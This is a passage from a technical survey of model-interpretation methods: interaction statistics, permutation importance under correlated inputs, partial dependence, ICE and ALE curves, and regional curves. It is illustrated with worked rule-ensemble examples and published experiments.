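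*SAILS* (2026) tests the fitted model directly, which avoids the slow process of refitting a model 100 times. It divides the range of an input into intervals, measures how much each case's prediction changes across an interval, and fits smooth curves that relate these changes to the other inputs. An F-test, a standard test in regression, then checks whether each curve differs from a flat line. The F-test assumes random noise, but a fitted model's predictions contain none, so the paper treats the p-values as a rough guide. A small p-value suggests an interaction in the fitted model but doesn't show that it exists in the data, which the bootstrap is meant to test.

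Even a reliable H measures only the strength of an interaction. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) points out that existing measures don't distinguish between two inputs that substitute for each other and one input that switches the other off. Consider three rule models with two independent inputs, each above 0.5 for half the cases. The first adds 6 if either input is above 0.5, so the inputs substitute for each other. The second adds 6 if $x_1$ is above 0.5 and $x_2$ is not, so a high $x_2$ switches off the effect of $x_1$. The third adds 6 only if both inputs are above 0.5, since it needs both to be high, as $r_1$ does. All three have a squared H of 0.33 and an unnormalised H of 1.5. To tell them apart, the analyst has to plot the surface for the pair, as Friedman and Popescu did for the Boston data.

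## Correlated inputs and predictions far from the data, 2004 to 2026

Correlated inputs distort the H-statistic largely because partial dependence overwrites one input in every case and leaves the others unchanged. Shuffling does much the same, using values from other cases. When inputs are correlated, many of the altered cases are unrealistic or impossible. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, give the examples of retired children and people who finished high school before they were born. The model still returns a prediction for such a case, although it was fitted to nothing like it. This is called extrapolation, and because of it shuffling and averaging lost much of the trust they had in 2001 over the following two decades.

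### Warnings from 2004 to 2008

The statistician Giles Hooker raised the problem in 2004. Inputs are usually so correlated that the training data fill only a small part of the space of possible combinations, and nothing controls a flexible model's predictions in the rest. In 2007 he proposed a replacement for partial dependence that ignores the empty regions. It looks for a function of $x_j$ and a function of all the other inputs that together come as close as possible to the model:

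$$\min_{f_j,\,g}\int \big(F(x) - f_j(x_j) - g(x_{\setminus j})\big)^2\,p(x)\,dx$$

Here $p(x)$ is the density of the data, so errors are weighted by how common such cases are. The idea is sound but hard to carry out. It requires an estimate of $p(x)$, which is poor when there are many inputs, and a good approximation to $g$, which may be as complicated as the model itself. Zhu and Apley call these methods cumbersome and know of few uses of them for importance scores.

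Carolin Strobl and her co-authors found a different fault in 2007, which affects the forests themselves. Split gain's bias towards inputs with many distinct values also makes forests choose those inputs too often, which inflates their importance scores. Drawing each tree's cases with replacement makes the bias worse.

Rule ensembles also have this split-selection bias because their rules come from trees. The lasso can reject a useless rule, but an input with many distinct values supplies more candidate rules, so one is more likely to fit the noise. Fokkema's `pre` package reduces the bias by default because its trees choose the input with a statistical test before searching for the best threshold.

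In 2008 Strobl's group proposed conditional permutation, a restricted form of shuffling for correlated inputs. As Zhu and Apley describe it, the method finds the inputs closely correlated with $x_j$, uses each tree's own thresholds on those inputs to sort the cases into bins, and shuffles $x_j$ only within each bin. It can then swap the number of rooms between two small houses, but not between a small house and a mansion.

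### The ten-input test

Hooker returned to the subject with Lucas Mentch and Siyu Zhou, in work that appeared between 2019 and 2021 and argued against ordinary shuffling altogether. Their main test has ten inputs, each uniform on 0 to 1, and a target function that is a plain weighted sum:

$$y = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5 + 0\,x_6 + 0.5\,x_7 + 0.8\,x_8 + 1.2\,x_9 + 1.5\,x_{10} + \text{noise}$$

The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. In one version all the inputs are independent, and in the other $x_1$ and $x_2$ have a correlation of 0.9. They drew 2,000 cases, fitted a linear model, a random forest and a neural network, measured each input's importance by shuffling its values, and repeated the whole procedure 50 times.

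Their Theorem 1 gives the score that the linear model should produce. Let $e$ be a case's error, $\hat\beta_j$ the fitted slope, and $x_j'$ the value that shuffling puts in place of $x_j$. The new error is $e + \hat\beta_j(x_j - x_j')$, so the squared error rises by

$$2e\,\hat\beta_j(x_j - x_j') + \hat\beta_j^2(x_j - x_j')^2$$

Averaged over all shuffles and all training cases, the first part is zero, because the errors of a least-squares fit are uncorrelated with every input. The second part averages to twice the variance of $x_j$, which leaves

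$$\text{score}_j = 2\hat\beta_j^2\,\text{Var}(x_j)$$

The formula does not include correlations between inputs. An input that is uniform on 0 to 1 has a variance of 1/12, so a slope of 1 gives a score of 0.167 whether or not the input is correlated with another.

As the theorem predicts, the linear models gave $x_1$ to $x_5$ equal importance in both versions. The forests and neural networks did the same when the inputs were independent. When $x_1$ and $x_2$ were correlated, however, both ranked the pair above $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$, even though all five have the same coefficient.

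Borgonovo and colleagues reran the test, and only the forest inflated the scores of the correlated pair. The networks' scores stayed close to those for independent inputs. The networks had an average squared error of about 0.01 on new cases, which is the variance of the noise, compared with 0.12 for the forest. A model that fits a linear function almost perfectly also extrapolates almost linearly. The inflation therefore depends on how well the particular model has learned the function, and networks do not always show it.

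### Why forests and networks go wrong away from the data

Hooker, Mentch and Zhou explained the inflation by extrapolation, and the mechanism differs between the two kinds of model.

A tree predicts the average output of the training cases in the same end group. Suppose the output rises with $x_1$ and depends on no other input, and $x_2$ is nearly a copy of $x_1$. The data then lie along a diagonal, and shuffling $x_2$ creates cases far from it, such as one with $x_1$ = 0.1 and $x_2$ = 0.9. A tree that splits on $x_2$ near the top groups this case with training cases that have a high $x_2$, and therefore a high $x_1$ and a high output. Other trees split on $x_1$ first and predict a low output. The forest averages the trees, so its prediction for this case depends on $x_2$ although the true output doesn't, and $x_2$ gets a positive importance score. When both inputs affect the output with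 slopes of the same sign, correlation also makes their effects rise and fall together. The pair then accounts for more of the variation in the output, and trees split on them more often. In the ten-input test, the variance of $x_1 + x_2$ is almost twice as large in the correlated version.

With neural networks, the problem is variability. Hooker's group trained 100 small networks on data of this kind, and the networks' predictions agreed near the diagonal but diverged away from it. These arbitrary differences also appear as variable importance.

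Two experiments by Zhu and Apley fit this account. In the first, they trained 100 networks, each on a fresh sample of 200 cases with two almost identical inputs that should have had about equal scores. The shuffling scores were right on average, at 0.47 and 0.51 (as square roots, in the units of the output), but for the most lopsided network they were 0.20 and 0.93. Cross-validation, which tests a model on held-out data, did not reveal the problem because the held-out cases lay along the same diagonal.

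The second experiment had 10,000 cases. The inputs $x_2$ and $x_3$ had a correlation of 0.9, and in the target function $x_1$ and $x_2$ were equally important and $x_3$ was less important. All three models explained about 97% of the variation in the output.

| Shuffling score (square root) | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 2.31 | 2.32 | 1.58 |
| Boosted trees | 2.29 | 2.04 | 1.77 |
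| Random forest | 2.29 | 1.87 | 2.01 |

With more data the network got the pattern right, but the forest ranked $x_3$ above $x_2$. When Zhu and Apley generated test cases with independent inputs, the boosted trees and especially the forest predicted them much less accurately than the network. More data seems to fix the network's variability but not the forest's bias.

Models that multiply inputs together can make much larger errors. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted a linear regression with a term for every pair of inputs to the Boston housing data, and it explained about 92% of the variation in prices on test data. Shuffling the share of land zoned for large plots raised the squared error by about 220, although the variance of the prices themselves is only 84. When the shuffle preserved the variable's relationship to the other inputs, the rise was 0.72. For one neighbourhood, mixing in values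 from other neighbourhoods led to a predicted median price of minus a million dollars, when the actual median was $8,800.

### What extrapolation does to a rule ensemble

None of these experiments included a rule ensemble, but the effect on one can be worked out directly from its formula. A rule contributes either its coefficient or nothing, so its contribution can't grow without limit as a product of two raw inputs can. A rule can still fire far more often in altered cases than in real ones.

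Suppose that $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the worked model are each above 0.5 in half of all cases, as before, but both are above 0.5 in only 5% of cases. Among the real cases with $x_1$ above 0.5, one in ten also has $x_2$ above 0.5, so $r_1$ adds 0.6 to their predictions on average. The partial dependence curve for $x_1$ still steps up by 3, because the analyst computes it by setting $x_1$ to a high value in every case, and $x_2$ is above 0.5 in half of them. Both inputs are therefore above 0.5 in half of the altered cases, compared with 5% of the real ones.

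Ordinary shuffling is just as insensitive. If the outputs equal the predictions plus noise, the score of $x_1$ remains 9.0. RuleFit's importance score does change, because it depends on the rule's support among the real cases. The score of $r_1$ drops from 2.60 to 6 × √(0.05 × 0.95) = 1.31. RuleFit's formula needs no predictions for artificial cases, an advantage its critics seldom mention.

In this example, the training data included some cases in the corner. The problem is worse when there are none. Consider an ensemble with a constant of 10 and two rules, one that adds 6 when $x_1$ is above 0.8 and one that adds 5 when $x_2$ is above 0.8. Each rule fires for 20% of the training cases, but they never fire together, so every prediction in the training data is 10, 15 or 16. Shuffling or averaging produces cases in which both inputs are above 0.8, so both rules fire and the prediction is 21.

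An averaged forest can't predict outside the range of the training outputs, because each tree predicts an average of those outputs and the forest averages the trees. A rule ensemble adds its terms, as boosted trees do, so its predictions can fall outside that range. RuleFit's caps on the linear terms don't prevent this, because they limit each input separately and the problem comes from the combination of inputs.

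The data can't show whether 21 is a sensible prediction. If the first rule were changed to "$x_1$ above 0.8 and $x_2$ at most 0.8" and the second to "$x_2$ above 0.8 and $x_1$ at most 0.8", with the same coefficients, they would fire for exactly the same training cases as before, so the training error and the lasso penalty would be the same. But when both inputs are high, neither rule would fire and the model would predict 10 instead of 21.

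The two models also differ in their partial dependence curves and importance scores. The partial dependence curve for $x_1$ jumps by 6 in the first model and by 6 × 0.8 − 5 × 0.2 = 3.8 in the second, which also contains a spurious interaction. RuleFit's scores for $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 2.4 and 2.0 in the first model and 2.2 each in the second. An analyst who fits one ensemble sees only one of these sets of numbers, depending on which rules the trees happened to produce.

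### Restricted shuffling and refitting

Shuffling can be restricted so that it produces only plausible cases. Strobl's bins do this, and the thresholds in a rule ensemble can define them. In the worked model with the 5% corner, one could shuffle $x_1$ only among cases on the same side of 0.5 in $x_2$. Where $x_2$ is low, $r_1$ can't fire, so the predictions don't change. Where $x_2$ is high, a tenth of the cases have a high $x_1$, so the old and new values fall on opposite sides of the $x_1$ threshold with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. The score is 0.5 × 0.18 × 36 = 3.24, compared with 9.0 for ordinary shuffling.

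Bins work poorly when an input is correlated with many others. Zhu and Apley point out that the bins must then be wide to contain enough cases, and wide bins let the extrapolation back in. A later approach avoids bins by predicting $x_j$ from the other inputs and shuffling only what the prediction misses:

1. Fit a model that predicts $x_j$ from all the other inputs.
2. For each case, subtract the predicted value from the actual one to get a remainder.
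3. Shuffle the remainders among the cases, and add each to the predicted value for its new case.
4. Compute the rise in error, as with ordinary shuffling.

Chamma, Engemann and Thirion (2023), in *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations*, use this approach because ordinary shuffling can give a useless input a positive score when it is correlated with a useful one. Suppose that $x_1$ and $x_2$ each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and that the output equals $x_2$ plus noise, so $x_1$ has no effect of its own. Because of noise in the training data, a linear fit might be $0.1x_1 + 0.9x_2$. The errors in the two slopes nearly cancel for real cases, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are usually close, and add only 0.002 to the squared error. Shuffling $x_1$ destroys the cancellation and raises this to 0.020, so the useless input gets a score of 0.018.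 Testing on more cases doesn't remove this score. Only more training data would, by improving the slopes.

If one shuffles only the remainders, $x_1$ stays close to $x_2$, the added error is still 0.002, and the score is zero. Chamma and colleagues prove that, with enough training and test data and a suitable model, their score for an irrelevant input goes to zero and the accompanying test has the intended rate of false alarms. Shuffling remainders can still produce values outside the range of the data, as Borgonovo and colleagues show with two inputs correlated at 0.95. They fix this by converting each input to a normal distribution by rank, shuffling the remainders of the converted inputs, and converting back. They prove that the new cases follow the same distribution as the old ones if the converted inputs are jointly normal, a condition that real data may not meet.

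The other remedy is to remove $x_j$ from the data, fit a new model, and measure how much less accurate it is, instead of testing the original model on altered cases. A variant shuffles $x_j$ in the training data before refitting, which makes the input useless but keeps the number of inputs the same. For a rule ensemble, both versions require growing new trees and rerunning the lasso for every input.

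Hooker, Mentch and Zhou tried four of these measures on their ten inputs, with ten samples of 200 cases. The measures gave the same ranking for the linear model, the forest and the network. In data on hourly bicycle rentals with 14 inputs, a forest's ordinary shuffling scores put temperature among the important inputs, but shuffling and refitting put it among the unimportant ones. An analyst who chose inputs by the ordinary scores might have kept temperature and dropped the year, which was more important to the refitted models.

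### The price of staying near the data

All of these remedies lower the scores of correlated inputs, including useful ones. For a linear model, Hooker's group show in a second theorem that the conditional score is

$$2\hat\beta_j^2 \times (\text{the variance of } x_j \text{ that the other inputs can't predict})$$

and that dropping the input and refitting gives half of this. In the worked model with the 5% corner, the conditional score of $x_1$ is 3.24. The best model without $x_1$ can add 0.6 for every case with a high $x_2$, and it loses 1.62, again half. Borgonovo and colleagues list the conditional scores for the ten-input test:

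| Input | Coefficient | All independent | $x_1$ and $x_2$ correlated at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$, $x_2$ | 1 | 0.167 | 0.033 |
| $x_3$, $x_4$, $x_5$ | 1 | 0.167 | 0.176 |
| $x_6$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $x_7$ | 0.5 | 0.042 | 0.044 |
| $x_8$ | 0.8 | 0.107 | 0.112 |
| $x_9$ | 1.2 | 0.240 | 0.253 |
| $x_{10}$ | 1.5 | 0.375 | 0.395 |

The scores from $x_3$ down should not change, so the 5% rise in the last column is presumably estimation error. The drop for $x_1$ and $x_2$ is real, and they now rank below $x_7$ even though their coefficients are 1 and its coefficient is 0.5.

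Borgonovo and colleagues call these values the ground truth. By that standard, the linear model and the network in their rerun were wrong under ordinary shuffling because they left the pair at about 0.167, though Zhu and Apley would say both models were right.

Hooker's group accept the shrinkage and call it the compensation effect. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ carry nearly the same information, either can replace the other, so they think a score should reflect how little the model would lose without one of them. They consider it worse for a score to depend on predictions in regions where nobody can check them, and they hold that any trustworthy alternative requires extra modelling. For a linear model, they offer a correction that divides the score by the input's unpredictable variance to recover the size of the coefficient. For other models, they suggest removing or shuffling the two inputs together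 and refitting, because no combination of single-input scores gives the importance of the pair.

Zhu and Apley consider underestimation just as bad as extrapolation. They aim to describe a given formula, and in the formula $\beta_1x_1 + \beta_2x_2 + \beta_3x_3$ a unit change in $x_1$ moves the prediction by $\beta_1$ however strongly the inputs are correlated. They therefore require that the score of an input with a separate additive term depend only on that term. Suppose all three inputs have a variance of 1, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are 1, $\beta_3$ is 0.5, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ are correlated at 0.9. The conditional score is then 0.38 for $x_1$ and 0.50 for $x_3$, so $x_3$ ranks above $x_1$ although its coefficient is half as large.

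They also object that refitting describes a different model, and that the result depends on how one fits it. Correlations can also change. Two inputs that moved together in the training data may later be controlled separately, and then the full coefficient of each matters.

Both sides reject ordinary shuffling for models that extrapolate badly. Zhu and Apley accept the quantity that shuffling is meant to measure but distrust the predictions it relies on, so their score adds up small changes in prediction near real cases. The next section covers this method with accumulated local effects.

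Much of the disagreement comes from the two sides asking different questions. Wolock, Gilbert and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing variable importance in survival analysis using machine learning*, distinguish an input's importance to a particular algorithm from its potential to improve prediction in the population. They study HIV vaccine trials, where investigators want to know which facts about participants are worth collecting to predict who will acquire the virus. If two questionnaire items give the same information, each should get a low score, although dropping both may be a serious mistake. Wolock and colleagues define their score for groups of inputs, so it can also measure the importance of the pair. An auditor, by contrast, may want to know whether a model uses a protected characteristic. A score that shrinks because a postcode carries the same information would mislead them.

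The case for describing the formula as it stands is weaker for rule ensembles than for linear models. Zhu and Apley's example works because the coefficient of $x_1$ has a definite value. In the example with the empty corner, two ensembles fit the data equally well and have the same lasso penalty, but give $x_1$ steps of 6 and 3.8. Each number correctly describes its formula, and the data don't favor either. Restricted shuffling avoids this problem because it uses only cases where the two ensembles agree.

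### How well curves rebuild the predictions

In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (September 2026), Selbæk and Hammer measured how much correlation between inputs damages partial dependence curves. For each new case, they add the mean prediction to the heights of the inputs' centred curves at that case's values, then compare the total with the model's prediction. Their measure is $R^2$, the share of the variation in the model's predictions that the total reproduces. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a total no better than the mean prediction.

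They prove that, when the inputs are independent, this sum is the best additive summary of the model and leaves out only the interactions. In the original worked model, the interaction in $r_1$ accounts for 2.25 of the total variance of 5.89, so the three curves reach an $R^2$ of 0.62, the highest that any three curves could reach. Multiplying each curve by a fitted coefficient therefore can't improve the fit when the inputs are independent. If it does improve the fit, the inputs are probably dependent or something else has given the curves the wrong scale.

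They tested this on artificial data with 2,000 cases and eight inputs. In the datasets with independent inputs, interactions supplied between none and three quarters of the signal. Fitted coefficients changed $R^2$ there by no more than 0.4% for three of the four models and lowered it by 1.5% to 4.1% for the random forest. In the correlated datasets, every pair of inputs had the same correlation and the interactions had a weight of one fifth in the signal. There, fitted coefficients improved $R^2$:

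| Model | Gain at correlation 0.30 | Gain at 0.60 | Gain at 0.85 | $R^2$ of the plain sum at 0.85 | $R^2$ with fitted coefficients at 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 1.4% | 4.8% | 7.1% | 0.885 | 0.947 |
| Random forest | 0.9% | 4.1% | 3.9% | 0.905 | 0.940 |
| Neural network | 2.4% | 18.0% | 59.0% | 0.541 | 0.813 |
| Support vector machine | 2.0% | 7.2% | 38.0% | 0.623 | 0.798 |

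The gains are averages over ten samples, so they don't exactly match the ratios of the last two columns. At a correlation of 0.85, the network's curves, taken at face value, recover little more than half of the variation in its predictions. The tree models' curves recover a much larger share of the variation in theirs.

Selbæk and Hammer suggest that trees' predictions stay close to the values they learned, while smooth models return inflated or deflated predictions away from the data, which stretches their curves. They say they have not tested this, and there is reason to doubt that it fully explains the results. The correlated datasets had yes/no outputs, and the curves described predicted probabilities, which stay between 0 and 1 for every model. Boosted trees also add up their outputs, as a rule ensemble does, and still lost little. That is mildly encouraging for rule ensembles, but their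 linear terms slope like a smooth model, and nobody has run the test on rule ensembles.

Selbæk and Hammer estimate that using plain curves loses 1% to 2% of $R^2$ at the correlations typical of real tables. On their own 13 real datasets, however, fitted coefficients raised the average $R^2$ of partial dependence from 0.702 to 0.805. Some of that gain may come from correcting other errors of scale, such as those caused by noise in the curves. Selbæk and Hammer left out a fourteenth dataset because its result dominated every average. On that dataset, the curves of the support vector machine did far worse than guessing its mean prediction. They disclose the exclusion and concede that it removed the clearest real example of the failure their theory predicts.

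An analyst can run the same check on a rule ensemble with one extra regression on the existing curves. A large gain is a reason not to take the curves at face value. A small gain is weaker evidence that they are reliable, particularly when the presenter has an interest in what they show, because researchers have found that people can deliberately make partial dependence curves misleading.

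## Curves for single cases, local changes and regions, 2013 to 2026

A partial dependence curve averages over all the cases and may describe none of them. In the worked model, for instance, the step of 3 for $x_1$ is the average of a step of 6 for half of the cases and 0 for the rest.

Two rules are enough to make a curve vanish altogether:

$$F(x) = 10 + 4\,I(x_1 > 0.5,\ x_2 > 0.5) + 4\,I(x_1 \le 0.5,\ x_2 \le 0.5)$$

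Raising $x_1$ past 0.5 increases the prediction by 4 if $x_2$ is above 0.5 and decreases it by 4 otherwise. If the inputs are independent and uniform on 0 to 1, the average prediction is 12 on both sides of the threshold, so the partial dependence curve for $x_1$ is flat. The curve for $x_2$ is flat too. The model uses only these two inputs, but a reader who saw only the curves would conclude that it ignores both.

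Statisticians have since tried to keep more of this information by drawing one curve per case, averaging only over cases near each value, or grouping cases whose curves agree.

### One curve for each case

Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, proposed drawing the individual curves that partial dependence averages. An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve shows the prediction for one case as one input varies and the case's other inputs stay fixed. The partial dependence curve is the average of these curves at each value of the varied input, so drawing the ICE curves takes no predictions beyond those used for partial dependence.

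Individual curves start at different heights, which makes their shapes hard to compare. In the worked model, the curves for $x_1$ start between 7 and 12, depending on $x_2$ and $x_3$. Goldstein and colleagues therefore centre each curve by subtracting its value at a reference point, usually the smallest or largest observed value of the input. The centred curves for $x_1$ form two lines, one flat and one with a step of 6.

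If $x_1$ is at most 0.5, the centred curve for $x_2$ falls steadily to −3. If $x_1$ is above 0.5, the curve falls to −1.5, jumps to +4.5 and ends at +3. The average of the two curves ends at zero, as if moving $x_2$ from one end of its range to the other made no difference.

When an input doesn't interact with any other, its centred curves are the same for every case. In a rule ensemble, a case's centred curve for an input depends only on which of the rules containing that input have all their other conditions met. The curves for an input that appears in three rules therefore have at most eight different shapes. A plot can show one line per shape, labelled with its share of the cases, instead of one line per case.

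Goldstein and colleagues applied individual curves to data from a clinical trial of 156 patients with depression, who received either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine. They fitted a flexible tree-based model to the patients' symptom scores after 15 weeks, using the treatment and 37 other inputs. The partial dependence on treatment was flat, but in the individual curves, switching from therapy to the drug changed the predicted score by between −3 and +3 points, a span of almost 20% of the range of observed scores. The model generally predicted better results from therapy for married patients and from the drug for unmarried ones.

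Such a pattern may exist only in the fitted model. To test this, Goldstein and colleagues simulated 19 datasets in which the input of interest had no interactions, refitted the model to each, and hid the real plot among the 19 new ones. If there is no interaction, a viewer has a 1 in 20 chance of picking the real plot. The depression plot was easy to pick out, but a plot of wine ratings against acidity was not, so the evidence for an interaction in the wine data was much weaker.

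Individual curves still extrapolate, but Goldstein and colleagues make the extrapolation visible by marking each curve with a dot at the case's actual value. They tested this on data with no cases in which both inputs were positive. A random forest's curves still rose in that region, and the absence of dots there showed that no data supported the rise. The previous section's ensemble with an empty corner has the same problem. Its curve for a case with $x_2$ = 0.9 climbs from 15 to 21 when $x_1$ passes 0.8, but the dot on any such curve lies to the left of the climb.

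Britton notes in *VINE* (2019) that with many cases the plot becomes a solid band of ink. A single score for each input avoids this. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2025), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations*, compute the standard deviation of each individual curve and average the results. For the two-rule model above, every curve has a standard deviation of 2, so both inputs score 2, while their partial dependence score, the standard deviation of the averaged curve, is zero. They prove that the new score is never smaller than the partial dependence score for models that add or multiply functions of separate inputs. The same is true of any model, because the standard deviation of an average of curves can't exceed the average of their standard deviations.

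The new score doesn't always reveal an interaction. For $x_1$ in the worked model, half of the curves have a standard deviation of 3 and the other half have a standard deviation of zero, so the score is 1.5, the same as for partial dependence. Palar and colleagues also report how much the standard deviations vary from curve to curve, which is 1.5 for $x_1$ and zero for $x_3$. They assume independent inputs, which is reasonable for engineers who choose their own design settings but much less reasonable for observational data.

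### Adding up local changes

Accumulated local effects (ALE) address extrapolation. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, introduced the method, and he and Zhu published the journal version in 2020. It changes each case only a little, to values close to its own:

1. Divide the range of the input into bins that contain equal numbers of training cases.
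2. For each case in a bin, compute the prediction with the input at the bin's upper edge and again at its lower edge, keep the other inputs as they are, and take the difference.
3. Average the differences within each bin.
4. Add up the averages from left to right.
5. Subtract a constant so that the curve averages zero over the cases.

Before the last step, the height of the curve at $v$ is

$$g_j(v) = \sum_{k=1}^{k(v)} \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i \text{ in bin } k}\big[F(z_k,\, x_{i\setminus j}) - F(z_{k-1},\, x_{i\setminus j})\big]$$

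where $z_{k-1}$ and $z_k$ are the edges of bin $k$, $n_k$ is the number of cases in it, and $k(v)$ is the bin that contains $v$.

ALE averages differences between predictions, not the predictions themselves. Friedman rejected the simple average of predictions near each value in 2001 because it mixes the effects of correlated inputs. If the model is $x_1 + x_2^2$, the difference across a bin of $x_1$ is the width of the bin, because $x_2^2$ is the same in both predictions and cancels. For an input that doesn't interact with any other, the ALE curve is the input's own function up to a constant, as with partial dependence.

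The two methods differ when inputs both interact and depend on each other. Take the worked model and eight cases in which $x_2$ is always somewhat higher than $x_1$. The values of $x_1$ are 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.75, and $x_3$ is 0.5 throughout. With four bins of two cases each, the calculation for $x_1$ is:

| Bin of $x_1$ | $x_2$ in the two cases | Differences | Average | Running sum | Centred | Rise in partial dependence |
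|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.15 | 0.20, 0.30 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| 0.15 to 0.35 | 0.40, 0.60 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| 0.35 to 0.55 | 0.70, 0.80 | 6, 6 | 6 | 6 | +3 | 3.75 |
| 0.55 to 0.75 | 0.85, 0.95 | 0, 0 | 0 | 6 | +3 | 0 |

The ALE curve steps up by 6 and the partial dependence curve by only 3.75. Partial dependence gives all eight cases a high $x_1$, including the three with $x_2$ at 0.4 or below, for which $r_1$ can't fire. No training case combines a high $x_1$ with such a low $x_2$. If the rule's only condition were "$x_1$ above 0.5", the model's predictions for the eight cases wouldn't change, but the partial dependence step would be 6. The ALE step is 6 for both versions of the rule, because it depends only on cases close to the threshold, where the two versions agree.

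Apley tested ALE by fitting a tree with 100 leaves to 200 cases, with two nearly equal inputs and a target function of $x_1 + x_2^2$. The ALE curves closely followed the true functions, but partial dependence was much too high for small $x_1$ because the tree overestimated the output in a corner of the input space with no data. He then added noise to the output, replaced the tree with a neural network, and repeated the experiment 50 times. The ALE curves were close to the truth every time, while the partial dependence curves were often too inaccurate to be useful.

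In his real example, he used 6,000 boosted trees to predict whether each of 30,162 people in US census data earned more than $50,000. The ALE and partial dependence curves were nearly identical, and the main gain from ALE was speed. ALE needs two predictions per case however many bins there are, so each curve took about nine seconds, compared with nine minutes for partial dependence at 100 values. Speed matters less for a rule ensemble, whose exact partial dependence curves take only one pass over the data.

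ALE curves can be hard to interpret. Each bin uses different cases, so the finished curve need not be the path of any one of them. In the example with eight cases, the step of 6 applies to people near the middle of the range, but the first case would gain nothing from a higher $x_1$.

Apley gives a purer example, the model $x_1x_2$ with two standard normal inputs whose correlation is $\rho$. The partial dependence curve for $x_1$ is flat at zero, while the ALE curve is $\rho(x_1^2 - 1)/2$. When the correlation is positive, raising $x_1$ tends to increase predictions for cases with a high $x_1$, because their $x_2$ is usually positive, and to reduce predictions for cases with a low $x_1$, because their $x_2$ is usually negative. Apley considers it unclear which curve is more meaningful and warns against reading either without looking at the interaction. ALE also averages within bins, so it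 can hide opposite effects as partial dependence does. Its curve is also flat in the two-rule model at the start of this section.

An ALE surface for a pair of inputs shows only their interaction, without their separate curves, so it can fall while the prediction rises. In the census model, the surface for age and working hours falls by 0.5 in log-odds as a 75-year-old's weekly hours rise from 35 to 80, but the prediction rises by about 0.6 once the curve for working hours is added back.

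### Bins and thresholds

Apart from its linear terms, a rule ensemble's prediction changes only at the rules' thresholds, so bin placement matters more than it does for a smooth model. If a threshold lies inside a bin, the rule's step in the ALE curve is its coefficient times the share of cases in that bin that meet the rule's other conditions. The step in the partial dependence curve is the same coefficient times the share of all cases that meet those conditions.

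The local share can depend heavily on where the bin starts and ends. In the previous section's version of the worked model, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each above 0.5 in half of the cases, but both are in only 5%. So $x_2$ is high for 90% of the cases with a low $x_1$ and for 10% of those with a high $x_1$. The ALE step for $x_1$ can then take three values:

| Condition in the rule | Number of bins | Cases that determine the step | Step |
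|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ above 0.5 | 10 | Those just above 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Either version | 11 | Those on both sides of 0.5 | 3.0 |
| $x_1$ at least 0.5 | 10 | Those just below 0.5 | 5.4 |

With ten bins, 0.5 is the edge between two of them, and which one contains the jump depends on whether the rule's condition includes $x_1 = 0.5$. The two versions of the rule are otherwise identical. This example is extreme because the share of cases with a high $x_2$ changes abruptly at the rule's threshold. If the share changed gradually, narrow bins on either side would give nearly the same answer.

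The curve can also omit the effect of a narrow rule that fires at neither edge of a bin, such as a rule that fires for $x_1$ between 0.52 and 0.58 when the bin runs from 0.5 to 0.6. Narrower bins would show the effect, but they contain fewer cases, which makes the local shares less reliable.

*BRP-GABLE* (2026), a rule-based method for several types of outcome, uses ALE to plot each numerical input's effect on the predicted risk in survival data, with 20 bins that each contain 5% of the cases. The plot can't show where within a bin a rule's threshold lies. The thresholds in a rule ensemble are known, though, so an analyst can check which bins contain them and how many cases lie on each side.

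### Curves for groups of cases

Individual curves show that cases differ but not which input is responsible. Goldstein and colleagues coloured the curves by a second input, which they chose themselves. In a random forest fitted to the Boston housing data, the average curve for house age was nearly flat. Colouring the curves by number of rooms suggested that predicted prices rose with age where houses had many rooms and fell where they had few.

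Methods that draw regional curves search for such groups automatically. *VINE* clusters individual curves with similar slopes and then looks for a simple condition that describes each cluster. Herbinger and colleagues criticise this order of steps, because the analyst has to choose the number of clusters and the conditions may overlap. In their example, *VINE* separated the curves sensibly when they asked for two clusters. When they asked for five, it merged them into three, two of which still mixed curves of different shapes.

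Their own method, REPID, searches for the conditions directly. It centres each individual curve on its own average height and then grows a tree that splits the cases, not on their outputs, but on the shapes of their curves:

1. For each possible split on another input, compute the average curve in each of the two groups.
2. Add up the squared distances between the individual curves and their group's average curve, at every plotted value.
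3. Keep the split with the smallest total, and repeat within each group until a further split no longer helps.

Herbinger and colleagues prove that the total depends only on the plotted input's interactions, because main effects cancel, which they do not do in the H-statistic. In the worked model, the curves for $x_1$ have an average squared distance of 2.25 from their overall average. Splitting at $x_2$ = 0.5 reduces this distance to zero, giving one group a step of 6 and the other a flat line. In the two-rule model from the start of this section, the same split turns the flat curve into a step of +4 and a step of −4.

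To illustrate the method, they simulated 500 cases in which the slope of $x_2$ was 16, 8, 0 or −8, depending on two other inputs. The average slope, 4, does not occur in any of the four groups. They fitted a random forest and obtained regional curves after two splits.

A tree that chooses one split at a time can miss interactions. Suppose the effect of $x_1$ is +4 when $x_2$ and $x_3$ are on the same side of 0.5 and −4 when they aren't. Splitting on $x_2$ alone leaves equal numbers of +4 and −4 effects in each group, so the split doesn't reduce the total variation in the effect within groups, and the search may stop without splitting at all.

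REPID also produces different groups for each plotted input, which is confusing when several inputs matter, and its curves extrapolate like any partial dependence curve. Herbinger, Wright and colleagues addressed both problems in 2023 with a generalisation called GADGET. It looks for groups that reduce the differences for several inputs at once, and it works with ALE and Shapley values as well as partial dependence. In their model of bicycle rentals, the curve for the hour of the day has a different shape on working days than on other days.

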